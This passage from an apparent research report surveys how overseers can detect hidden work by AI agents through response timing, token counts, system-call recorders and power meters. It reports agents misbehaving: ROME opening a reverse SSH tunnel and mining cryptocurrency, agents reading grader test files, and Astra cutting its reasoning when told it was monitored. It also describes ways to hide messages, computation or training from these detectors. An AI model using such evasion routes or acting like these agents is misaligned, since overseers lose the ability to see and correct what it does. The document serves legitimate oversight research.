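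A stricter threshold could do the same in one round, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 100,000 for about half the alarms to be genuine. If the noise is independent and normal, this would require twice as many tokens. For SparSamp, that is about 170,000 tokens from each session, far more than most conversations contain. To confirm the false-alarm rate with 95 percent confidence, the overseer would also need about 300,000 honest sessions without a false alarm.

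Timing is therefore more useful when other evidence has already narrowed the search. If one in ten of the sessions under suspicion contained a hidden message, about 92 percent of the original test's alarms would be correct.

### What a null result means

When a test finds no delay, the useful result is an upper limit on any delay that could have been present. The main goal in *Side-channel leakage verification using statistical approach* (Kario, 2025), a presentation on testing encryption software at Red Hat, is to show that leaks are absent, not only to find them.

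Suppose the investigator measures 85,000 suspect tokens, each with 5 ms of independent noise, and finds an average 0.01 ms above a known honest mean. The 99 percent upper limit on the difference is 0.01 + 2.33 × 5/√85,000, or 0.05 ms. If drift could have hidden another 0.1 ms, the result rules out an average delay of more than 0.15 ms per token. At the speeds in published tests with the full vocabulary, that excludes sorted Discop but not SparSamp. A test on 1,000 tokens might also find no significant delay, but its upper limit, including drift, would be about 0.5 ms.

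The limit applies to the average over the runs tested. If only 1 percent of the tokens came from replies with hidden messages, an average delay of 0.15 ms per token could come from a delay of 15 ms per token in those replies. The investigator should also look for a small group of unusually slow replies.

No timing test can put a limit on hidden work that takes no extra time, such as choosing the seed or reasoning within an ordinary forward pass. A sender might also be able to remove almost all of SparSamp's delay. Once the sampler has chosen a token, it can calculate the message-shifted random number for the next one, so the sender could run this calculation on the main processor while the GPU runs the next forward pass.

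A null result is also uninformative when response time does not depend on the work done, as on a server that releases tokens at fixed intervals. An investigator can check for this by adding a known delay to an honest sampler and seeing whether the test detects it.

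## Token counts as evidence of hidden reasoning

A token count does not depend on how busy the server is, so it avoids most of the noise that makes timing tests difficult. Some providers report it even for reasoning they hide. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the usage record from a request in which OpenAI's o4-mini solved a short problem. The model generated 2,950 tokens, of which 326 made up the answer. The user paid for the other 2,624 but could not read them.

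For a standard transformer of known size, an overseer can use the token count to estimate fairly well how much computation the model did. But the count does not show what the computation was for, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing any tokens.

### How a row of dots adds computation

A forward pass takes about the same amount of arithmetic whatever the token is, so a dot adds about as much computation as a word in a proof.

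At each position in the text, the network produces internal values that later positions can read through attention. A model can therefore calculate something about the question at the position of a dot and use the result at the answer position, while anyone reading the text sees only dots. Researchers call tokens like these filler tokens.

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, let a model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of dependent ones. Only the token itself goes back to the bottom layer, and since every token is a dot, it can't carry an intermediate result. In a 60-layer model, a chain of dependent steps can therefore pass through at most 60 layers, however many dots there are. Written reasoning allows longer chains because the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back.

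*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) gives a formal version of the argument. If the number of filler tokens grows only polynomially with input length, a transformer can still solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that fixed-depth circuits can solve. With sufficiently long written reasoning, it can solve problems outside that class, such as determining whether two points in a network are connected. A long secret calculation in which each step depends on the last would therefore need tokens that carry the intermediate results, perhaps in coded form.

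### From trained to untrained filler

Pfau and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to use filler. They trained a small Llama model, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model sees a list of short digit strings and has to decide whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. Among 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

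Dots suit this puzzle because a model can check the pairs independently. At each dot, one layer can add a pair of inputs and the next can check for a third input that completes the sum. At the answer position, the model then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot.

With 12 inputs, the model was right 100 percent of the time when it had dots and 66 percent when it had to answer immediately, even though the version without dots trained for five times as long. With six inputs, it could learn the puzzle either way. On a related task of counting matching pairs, the best accuracy was 93.6 percent with filler, 78.7 percent without it and 95.1 percent with written steps.

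The model learned to use the dots only because half of its training examples showed the pair sums written out. When trained on dots alone, it scored about 71 percent on a harder version of the task, no better than when it answered immediately. Training on reasoning in which each step depended on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning, failed in eight of nine runs. Large commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better on ordinary test questions when given filler.

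Later models use filler without any such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, three large Chinese models with public weights. They placed dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer, and did not let the models reason in words.

| Task | Model | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
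| Add a number to one remembered fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two remembered facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 48% |
| Find a letter in a remembered name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 46% |

One question, for example, asked for the age at which Mozart died plus 93. The gains grew with the amount of filler, then levelled off or shrank with large amounts. Qwen 3 480B, though large, improved only from 43 to 47 percent on the letter task and did not improve on addition. Brauer and colleagues also cite tests by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 percent on questions that link three facts.

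In most of these tests the filler was part of the prompt, so a server would record it as input and could process it in parallel with little delay. An overseer who checked only output tokens would miss it. But Kimi K2.5 could also produce the filler itself, and did so in 71 percent of attempts when asked. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7 percent to 39.2 percent with 25 dots and to 45.8 percent with 25 counting tokens.

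### Reading the hidden steps

Someone with access to a model's internal values can sometimes find out what it calculated during the filler. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the internal values at any layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. When DeepSeek V3 added the numbers from two facts, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually appeared but the sum did not.

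To check that the dots affected the answer, the researchers copied the stored values for 100 dots from one addition question into another that used a different fact. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases.

They then tried to recover the hidden numbers and names without knowing them in advance. Their program collected the tokens that the lens found at the dots, discounted those common across questions, and passed the 50 strongest to another language model, which had to guess what the first model had been working on without seeing the question or the answer. For questions that the first model answered correctly, the better of two guessing models included the hidden values in its top two guesses 82 to 94 percent of the time.

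The tasks made this easier than it would be in a real investigation, because each had an intermediate result that a word or number could express, and none of the models was trying to hide it. An intention to deceive might not correspond to any one token. The method also requires the model's full internal values, which providers of closed models do not release.

A row of dots would look odd to someone reading the text, but less conspicuous filler may also work. Pfau and colleagues got their result on the pair-counting task with filler that repeated the input, and Brauer and colleagues found that counting helped about as much as dots, while scrambled sequences helped less. A wordy introduction to an answer might work too, although neither team tested one. An unusually long answer is therefore weak evidence of hidden computation, since it may only be wordy.

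Token counts can also overstate the reasoning behind an answer. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model 50 school mathematics problems, with and without a hint that stated the correct answer. They cut off its written reasoning at regular points and asked five times at each point for an immediate answer. The model typically settled on its final answer after 73 percent of the reasoning without the hint, and after 3 percent with it. With the hint, it still wrote out the rest of a plausible solution. An overseer who used the length of that solution to measure effort would mostly have been counting text written after the model had settled on its answer.

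### More tokens for lies

A token count might be higher for some kinds of behaviour than for others, even if it doesn't show what the model reasoned about. People usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models likewise generate more reasoning tokens when they lie.

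The study tested Google's Gemma-4-e4b, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9b and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 210 multiple-choice questions. For each answer, the model was instructed to play a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter", who answers without regard for the truth. The model could reason at any length but had to answer with a single letter, so nearly all the variation in response length came from the reasoning. The analysis covered 11 to 20 answers for each combination of model, question and role.

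When instructed to act as truth-tellers, the models chose the correct answer at least 99.9 percent of the time, and as liars they chose a wrong one 96 to 98 percent of the time. The researchers excluded answers that did not fit the assigned role.

| Model | Reasoning tokens for truthful answers, compared with lies | Compared with careless answers | Careless answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
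| Gemma | 10.3% fewer | 9.4% fewer | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 50.9% fewer | 51.8% fewer | 76.1% |
| Qwen | 68.0% fewer | 75.3% fewer | 41.2% |

GPT-OSS used about twice as many reasoning tokens when lying as when answering truthfully, and Qwen used about three times as many.

Careless answers took about as many tokens as lies in Gemma and GPT-OSS, and 29 percent more in Qwen. Morales and colleagues had predicted that they would take the fewest, because a model that does not care about the truth has no need to work it out. GPT-OSS was right in 76 percent of its careless answers and still used about twice as many tokens as when it was telling the truth. A high token count is therefore not specific to lies, or even to false answers.

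Some of the extra tokens probably came from the role instructions rather than from lying. In examples of the models' reasoning, a model playing the liar first found the correct answer, then ruled it out and chose among the other three. But the models also spent tokens working out what the role required, and sometimes considered whether the instruction was a test of their safety training. The careless role also contradicted an instruction elsewhere in the prompt to think carefully. Morales and colleagues did not count how often each of these happened, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from lying.

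Gemma skipped its reasoning altogether in 28.4 percent of truth-telling trials, 8.2 percent of careless ones and 5.8 percent of lying ones. Despite this large difference, the presence of reasoning would be a poor test for lying. Flagging every reply that contained reasoning would catch 94 percent of the lies but also flag 72 percent of the truthful replies. If lies and truthful replies were equally common, only about 57 percent of the flagged replies would be lies.

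The researchers reported a difference between groups and did not test whether a token count can identify a single lie. They compared truthful and false answers to the same questions, while an overseer usually sees one answer and does not know how many tokens a truthful one would have used. The difference also varied with the type of question. Gemma used 23 percent more tokens to lie on questions that involved applying a rule, but showed no significant difference on questions about what is generally the case.

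The models were also all open, two were small, and every lie was told on instruction. A model that had learned to deceive might not need to deliberate about it. There is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond instructed lies. Morales and colleagues cite an analysis by Taylor and Bergen in which four models, including GPT-OSS, reasoned longer when they misrepresented their own actions without being told to.

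### Reasoning that needs no written tokens

Newer models can solve more problems without writing down any steps, so the same token count may now accompany much more reasoning than before. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that this ability improves as a model gets better at predicting ordinary text during its initial training, which is measured as lower perplexity. Some changes to the network's design also improve it. They call unwritten reasoning an imperfect stand-in for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring of written reasoning to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

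A token-count baseline from an older model can miss hidden reasoning in its successor. Suppose the older model needed 400 reasoning tokens for a task and the successor needs only 50. The successor could use another 350 tokens for something else and still match the older model's count. An investigator can avoid this by measuring the successor itself on honest work. But the new baseline would not help if the successor did the other work inside the forward passes it was already running, because the count would stay at 50.

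Some new designs also do more computation per token. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, uses recurrent depth, which means it feeds information from a later layer back to an earlier one and runs some layers again before producing a token. If every layer ran twice, 50 tokens would take about as much arithmetic as 100 tokens in a conventional model of the same size. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without written steps were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1, in one independent test.

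That figure is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. If Fable completed 20 percent of the tasks, its odds would be 0.25. Odds 8.6 times as high would be 2.15, or a success rate of about 68 percent.

It is unclear how much of Astra's improvement comes from its repeated layers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives two explanations that researchers have proposed for Astra's sparser reasoning. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes and so need fewer tokens to correct them, or the repeated layers may do reasoning that the model would otherwise have written out. A lower token count is equally consistent with both explanations. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said that Astra's depth of computation per token is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that the repetition is modest so far.

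A model may also use fewer reasoning tokens because it is being monitored. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, a news report on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes tests in which OpenAI told Astra that the company was monitoring its reasoning. In some cases, Astra then generated far fewer reasoning tokens. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning tokens, even at the highest reasoning settings. In Gemma, missing reasoning was most common when the model was telling the truth, so a count of zero can accompany both truthful answers and attacks.

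Latent chain-of-thought models go further and never turn their reasoning steps into tokens. Each step remains a list of internal values. A provider could count these steps, but they would not appear in an ordinary count of generated tokens. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) discusses inspecting them by training a classifier on the internal values or by translating the values into text. It is unclear how much of the information in written reasoning these methods can recover.

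A low token count can still rule out some hidden work. A model that generated no reasoning tokens could only have done work that fits within the forward passes for its visible answer. *Think Fast* (2026) offers a way to measure that limit by estimating the length of task that frontier models can complete when told not to write out their reasoning. A count of zero would be fairly good evidence that a model did not do a task well beyond that length, provided the count was accurate and the agent had no other tools. As models improve, the limit will rise and a low count will rule out less.

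### Whether reported counts can be trusted

A provider that suspects one of its own agents of hidden reasoning can count the tokens on its server. Customers and outside auditors normally have to rely on the provider's report. Because providers charge by the token, research on this problem has focused on overreporting, which can be expensive for customers because hidden tokens often outnumber answer tokens by ten to one or more.

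A provider's token counts could conceal an agent's undeclared work by leaving out the tokens used for it. Inflated counts could also conceal such work. If a provider routinely reported 1,000 tokens for tasks that took 500, an agent could use another 500 for undeclared work without changing the reported total.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit by a trusted third party that does not see most of the hidden reasoning. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and uses a program chosen by the auditor to turn each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then combines cryptographic hashes of these embeddings into a single short code, which it gives to the auditor. The provider cannot change the tokens afterwards without changing the code.

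In CoIn, an auditor picks tokens at random, asks the provider for their embeddings and the hashes needed to rebuild the code it committed to, and checks that the result matches. A match confirms that the provider committed to a particular set of tokens, but those tokens could be nonsense added to raise the bill. So the auditor also uses trained classifiers to check whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. In tests, CoIn caught up to 94.7 percent of inflated counts. When the provider had forged a tenth of the tokens, it caught 40.1 percent.

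Wang, Sun and colleagues proposed PALACE, a method that needs no access to the hidden reasoning during an audit. A language model learns to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer, and flags a reported count that is too far from its prediction. An investigator of hidden work needs a similar estimate of how much reasoning honest work on the same text would take.

The estimates are rough, however. In the paper's example, 63.81 percent of PALACE's predictions were within 33 percent of the true count, while simpler methods did not reach 50 percent. For the o4-mini request about the ship, a margin of 33 percent is 866 tokens. An agent could fit a fair amount of unrelated reasoning into that margin without being flagged. PALACE also learns from examples of hidden reasoning that the provider supplies.

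Both audits fail against a provider that tries to pass them. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a dishonest provider could raise its counts without detection. It included a third audit, designed for services that show the reasoning text but not how the model divided it into tokens. The same text can correspond to several token sequences of different lengths, so the text alone does not determine the count.

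| Audit | What the auditor checks | Undetected or accepted over-reporting |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether the submitted reasoning looks relevant | 1,469% on average |
| PALACE | Whether the count is close to a prediction | 247% on average |
| Statistical test on visible reasoning | Whether many reports are consistent overall | 50.85% in total |

At the CoIn figure, an honest $100 bill for reasoning would become $1,569. The PALACE figure measures how far the provider could raise the auditor's predictions when the provider supplied the training data.

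In each case the auditor checks something related to the token count without confirming that the model generated those tokens. The provider also controls the evidence and can often run the audit privately before it submits a report. Hoque and colleagues found that some precautions help. When the auditor chose CoIn's classifier only after the provider had committed to its tokens, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73 percent to at most 28 percent. But a provider could still pass with any false report that looked plausible.

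These tests covered inflated counts, so they do not measure how well the same audits would detect omitted tokens. Response time offers a rough check for omissions, because hidden tokens take time to generate. On a server that needs 25 milliseconds per token, 2,624 reasoning tokens take about 66 seconds. If the provider reported only 500, it would have to explain the other 53 seconds or so. Morales and colleagues found a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between reasoning tokens and total response time on their own machines, but only 0.78 for the model they used through a commercial service. This check could reveal a large omission but would probably miss a small one.

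Hoque and colleagues conclude that a reliable count requires evidence the provider does not control. A trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a processor, could count the tokens and sign the result. This would be enough to verify the count when the reasoning is visible. When the reasoning is hidden, the provider could still send the hardware text that the model never generated and get a valid signature for it. The proof would also have to cover the model's computation, or a third party would have to rerun the model.

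## Power, system and network records of undeclared work

Firewalls, operating systems and power meters also record what a computer does, without relying on an AI model or its provider to report it. In one incident, firewall alerts led researchers to an agent that was using their processors to mine cryptocurrency.

### The ROME incident

The agent was ROME, a coding model that an Alibaba-affiliated team describes in *Let It Flow* (2025). The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt, or episode, took place in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent could run commands and code.

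Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first assumed it was an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured rule for outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside.

But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers then compared the alert times with their system records and the logs of the training episodes. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent had used tools and run code. The model's logs for those episodes contained the commands that had caused the traffic.

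In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to a computer outside Alibaba's cloud. SSH is a standard encrypted connection for controlling a computer remotely. A firewall can block SSH connections started from outside, but in a reverse tunnel the inside computer starts the connection, and the outside computer can then send commands back through it. The agent also diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining. No prompt asked for either action, and the tasks did not require them.

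Matching the firewall alerts to the logs by time was decisive because neither record was enough alone. The firewall could identify the server and the kind of traffic but not the program responsible, so either a break-in or a misbehaving agent could have caused the alerts. The logs contained the commands, but the team trained ROME on more than a million recorded attempts and had no reason to read these few until it used the alert times to find them.

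A match in time is weak evidence if it could easily happen by chance. The team's sandbox system can run tens of thousands of environments at once, so some agent is probably running code at almost any moment, and the match has to involve particular episodes. If the suspicious episodes took up 5 percent of a server's running time, for example, five unrelated alerts would all fall within them with probability 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. The team's account of the incident gives no such figures, but the logged commands explained the traffic directly, which is stronger evidence than timing.

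The team later tightened the restrictions on the model and changed its training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. Neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately responded to Axios, so the details come from the team's own account. ROME left its commands readable in the logs. If it had concealed them, the team would have had only the traffic and the missing GPU time as evidence.

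### What system recorders capture

An agent's log can omit much of what happens on its machine. The log usually lists the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results. If the agent runs a script, the log has one line for that command but doesn't list the files the script opened or the computers it contacted.

A recorder can capture these details through system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. Every program, including the agent and its scripts, has to make a system call to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

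In an example from *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), an attacker has tampered with an agent's instructions for checking citations. The agent runs a script whose name suggests that it refreshes stored data. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys to an outside server, then checks the citations as expected. The agent's log contains one successful command, while the system calls show that the script opened the key file and connected to the server.

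Network records could also have revealed two incidents that OpenAI disclosed and Bühler and colleagues cite. In one, an agent already had the data it needed but uploaded it to a public text-sharing site to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In the other, agents that were required to use only local files passed a spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service because a fault prevented them from reading each other's files.

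Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, automated the kind of matching that the ROME team did by hand. Their recorder reads the messages between the agent and its model on the agent's machine, where they are not encrypted, and collects system calls at the same time. It uses three clues to link a message to an action:

- The agent's process, or one that it started, performed the action.
- The action followed the message within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
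- A file name, web address or command in the message also appears in the system call.

A second language model then checks the combined record for suspicious behaviour. In one test, a coding agent followed a link in a project's instructions to a web page with a hidden prompt, then sent a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model judged the agent's actions inconsistent with its task. This single demonstration doesn't provide a false-alarm rate. The recorder slowed three programming tasks by 0.4 to 4.9 percent, so anyone who also times the agent should keep the recorder running during the honest baseline.

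AgentSpy, which does not need a second model, runs the agent in a small virtual machine, records system calls and network traffic, and summarises each run as a list of commands, files and outside computers, with a count for each. Bühler and colleagues gave 77 tasks to three models and ran each task three times per model. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the task's tests. Two researchers independently checked these 88 for activity unrelated to the task and found it in 16, or 18 percent.

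| Model | Combinations in which all runs passed | With unrelated activity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (Z.ai) | 21 | 3 (14%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 27 | 11 (41%) |

In eight of the 16 combinations, the agent contacted an online service that the task did not call for. In six, all with the DeepSeek model, it read the test files that would grade its work. In five, it explored the surrounding system. Some combinations showed more than one of these behaviors.

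Bühler and colleagues counted a combination toward the 18 percent if any of its three runs included unrelated activity, so the share of individual runs could be much lower. They also defined unrelated activity broadly, counting one agent because it had searched the web for the titles of suspicious references while checking citations. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often agents work in secret. Still, the agents had passed every test in these runs, so a correct result is poor evidence that an agent did nothing else.

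AgentSpy helps find unusual runs by calculating how similar repeated runs of a task are. It compares proportions, so it doesn't distinguish a run that contacts one site 10 times and another twice from a run that contacts them 20 and 4 times. Hidden work that occurred in every run would not lower the similarity either, so an investigator would still need a baseline without hidden work.

AgentSpy can also raise an alarm when a system call breaks a fixed rule, such as a ban on reading private keys. Bühler and colleagues tested this on 50 runs with five kinds of attack. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those attacks. It raised no alarm in the other 32 runs, although with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9 percent. In all four attacks it missed, a script had added an attacker's address to the settings of a code project. The change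 was inside the agent's permitted folder, and it would do harm only if the agent later uploaded the code.

These recorders run on the machine where the agent uses its tools, but the model often runs elsewhere. They would record a script that encrypts a message, but not reasoning inside the model. An agent that gained administrator rights on the machine might also be able to switch them off, though it would find it harder to interfere with a firewall or power meter on separate equipment.

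### Finding hidden training in power use

Several recent studies examine whether power records could help verify agreements that limit the training of AI models. These studies aim to detect violations by the company that operates the GPUs, but the same measurements could reveal an agent that diverts GPUs to its own work.

GPUs have built-in sensors. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) look for training in nine readings that a GPU reports once a second, including its power, temperature and memory use. But Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the operator's own software reads these sensors and could forge the values or replay old ones. A company can use the built-in sensors to watch its own agent if the agent cannot alter the readings, but an outside inspector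 needs a separate meter.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and took 10 million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current during the step that updates the model's parameters.

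The two researchers also disguised training as inference in four ways, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent in the examples they report. The hardest to detect was mixing small updates, which changed only a few added parameters, into a long stream of inference. A classifier trained without examples of this disguise detected an estimated 48 to 88 percent of the recordings of it (a 95 percent confidence interval). Adding a separate test for the dip raised the estimate to between 98 and 100 percent.

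#### Following the rhythm of a datacentre

A power meter on a whole datacentre can pick up a slower pattern. When many GPUs train one model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use this rhythm to detect training in a facility whose operator has declared only inference.

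The rhythm is not perfectly steady, because every round has to wait for the slowest GPU. The detector therefore follows it as it changes. It splits five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for the sequence of frequencies, one per frame, with the highest score

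V = (1/N) [Σ Lⱼ(kⱼ) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|].

N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the position of the chosen frequency in frame j, and Lⱼ is the logarithm of the fluctuation at that frequency relative to the frame's median. The second sum penalizes changes in frequency. A sequence that follows a strong, slowly drifting rhythm therefore gets a high score, while the penalty cancels most of what a sequence gains by jumping between random peaks.

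In simulated data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector found every training run when the rhythm's frequency typically drifted by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96 percent of runs when the typical drift was 1.5. A test for a fixed frequency found 98 percent of runs with no drift but only 23 percent when the typical drift was 0.4. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, which largely cancel a one-second rhythm, it found only about a third of runs.

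Of eight concealment methods, only an extreme version of one hid a large share of training from the detector. In that method, the operator varied the amount of work in each round so widely that no steady rhythm remained. The strongest form hid training in 73 percent of five-minute recordings and should not slow the GPUs. But it made learning less efficient, so a small test model needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same quality. Better training settings reduced the extra compute only to 81 percent.

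An inspector can combine many recordings to catch a run that one recording would miss. For each recording, Kimpson and colleagues calculate p, the probability that declared work would score at least as high. They convert it to

e = 1/(2√p)

and multiply the values of e as recordings accumulate. They raise the alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. For honest work p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes the average value of e equal to 1. If the recordings are independent, the product then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever exceeding 1,000, however long the inspector watches. A recording with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so five of these in a row would raise the alarm after 25 minutes.

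This procedure caught 44 percent of the best-concealed runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day. For nearly all of the remaining 13 percent, the product was not growing on average, so watching for longer would not have helped.

No one has yet tested the detector on a real datacentre. The simulated training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to design the simulated inference themselves. An operator could smooth the rhythm with energy storage between the GPUs and the meter. Other computing that repeats about once a second could cause false alarms.

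#### Learning only the declared work

A detector can also learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this with 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200 GPU. The declared activities were generating text, processing prompts and sitting idle. The detector learned from no examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training.

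In a separate day of recordings, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the median detection delay was 3 seconds. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. It raised no alarms while the GPU was generating text, but that test was too short to rule out a rate of as many as six false alarms an hour.

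This approach is suited to cases where the type of undeclared work is not known in advance. The detector was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the GPU ran non-AI computations, so it might also detect mining, which Kimpson did not test. But an alarm only indicates that the GPU is doing something unlike the declared work. The detector also cannot identify undeclared work of a permitted kind. If the declaration includes generating text, an agent could generate text for its own purposes and the GPU's current would look normal.

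The method depends on honest recordings of the declared work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold with 340 windows of this work. When he added 18 windows of training to them, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training, where a training program shared the GPU with an inference program. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so an inspector would not have noticed the failure. Testing the detector with ordinary training would not have exposed the failure either, because the detector still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training. The inspector needs test examples that resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training might.

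### How much computation a power meter can miss

An inspector might instead try to calculate hidden work from the total energy used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that this works poorly, because the same energy can power very different amounts of computation. On an Nvidia A100, an older GPU, one operation on 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The difference came mainly from the values being multiplied, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. An 8-bit operation could take as little as 0.51 picojoules.

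An operator could therefore run the declared work on numbers that need little energy and spend the savings on hidden 8-bit work. Let h be the share of the GPU's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses. As a multiple of that capacity, the energy available for hidden work is enough for at most

h × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26,

where 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the GPU uses apart from the computation. The hidden work also has to fit into the remaining time. The A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, which gives a second limit of 2(1 − h). The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where both are 1.16.

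In the worst case, the number of hidden operations that the meter cannot rule out is larger than the number the GPU could perform if it spent all its time on declared work. This is an upper bound, because a real schedule may not reach all the extremes that favour hiding at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work that used 41% of the GPU's capacity in a run that consumed no more energy than an honest one.

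With several further checks and assumptions, the bound falls to 0.059 of an A100's capacity. The inspector would have to rerun the declared work and know the GPU's clock speed, which no available method can reliably establish from outside. They would also have to assume that the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two pieces of a language model that the researchers measured. The bound would still allow 1.8 × 10¹³ hidden operations a second, as much arithmetic as the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples needs for about 130 tokens a second.

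### From hours to fractions of a millisecond

Proposals for power meters concern work on a much larger scale than hiding a message. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes such sensors among six ways to verify rules on AI, along with devices that intercept data passing between chips. It considers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

The table compares this with the extra time for hidden work in a single 500-token reply on a server that takes 25 milliseconds per token.

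| Hidden work | Extra processor time | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Training or mining on one GPU | Often hours | Power or supply current; firewall log for mining |
| Drafting the reply 256 times to hide 8 bits | 53 minutes on average | Server's token count |
| Generating 500 hidden reasoning tokens | 12.5 seconds | Server's token count |
| Encrypting a short message with a script | Usually under a second | Process and file records |
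| Hiding a message with SparSamp | 0.04 seconds | None of the records in this section |

An hour of mining takes 90,000 times as long as SparSamp's extra work. Mining also loads a GPU differently from inference and needs an external network connection, so it can leave traces in several records at once.

Detection depends on the type of work as well as the amount. Drafting a reply 256 times takes nearly an hour of GPU time, but all of it is ordinary text generation, so a detector like Kimpson's would classify it as declared work. It would do so even when the GPU was supposed to be idle, because it is trained to recognise both text generation and idling but doesn't check when each should occur. To find the extra drafting, the inspector would have to compare the periods of activity with a log of users' requests.

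A fast current probe might help measure much shorter delays. At 10 million readings a second, it takes 800 readings in the 0.08 milliseconds that SparSamp adds to each token. If the current rises and falls clearly with every token, an investigator could time the gaps between tokens without trusting the server's clock. Neither study with a current probe tried this, and the probe would not remove the drift between server restarts.

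Network records are most useful when an agent contacts a computer it has no reason to contact, as ROME did. A message hidden in an ordinary reply goes to an expected recipient, so its destination isn't suspicious. The recipient may be easier to catch, because a recorder on the recipient's machine could capture the script that extracts the message and the key file the script opens.

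## Recomputing outputs from a fixed random seed

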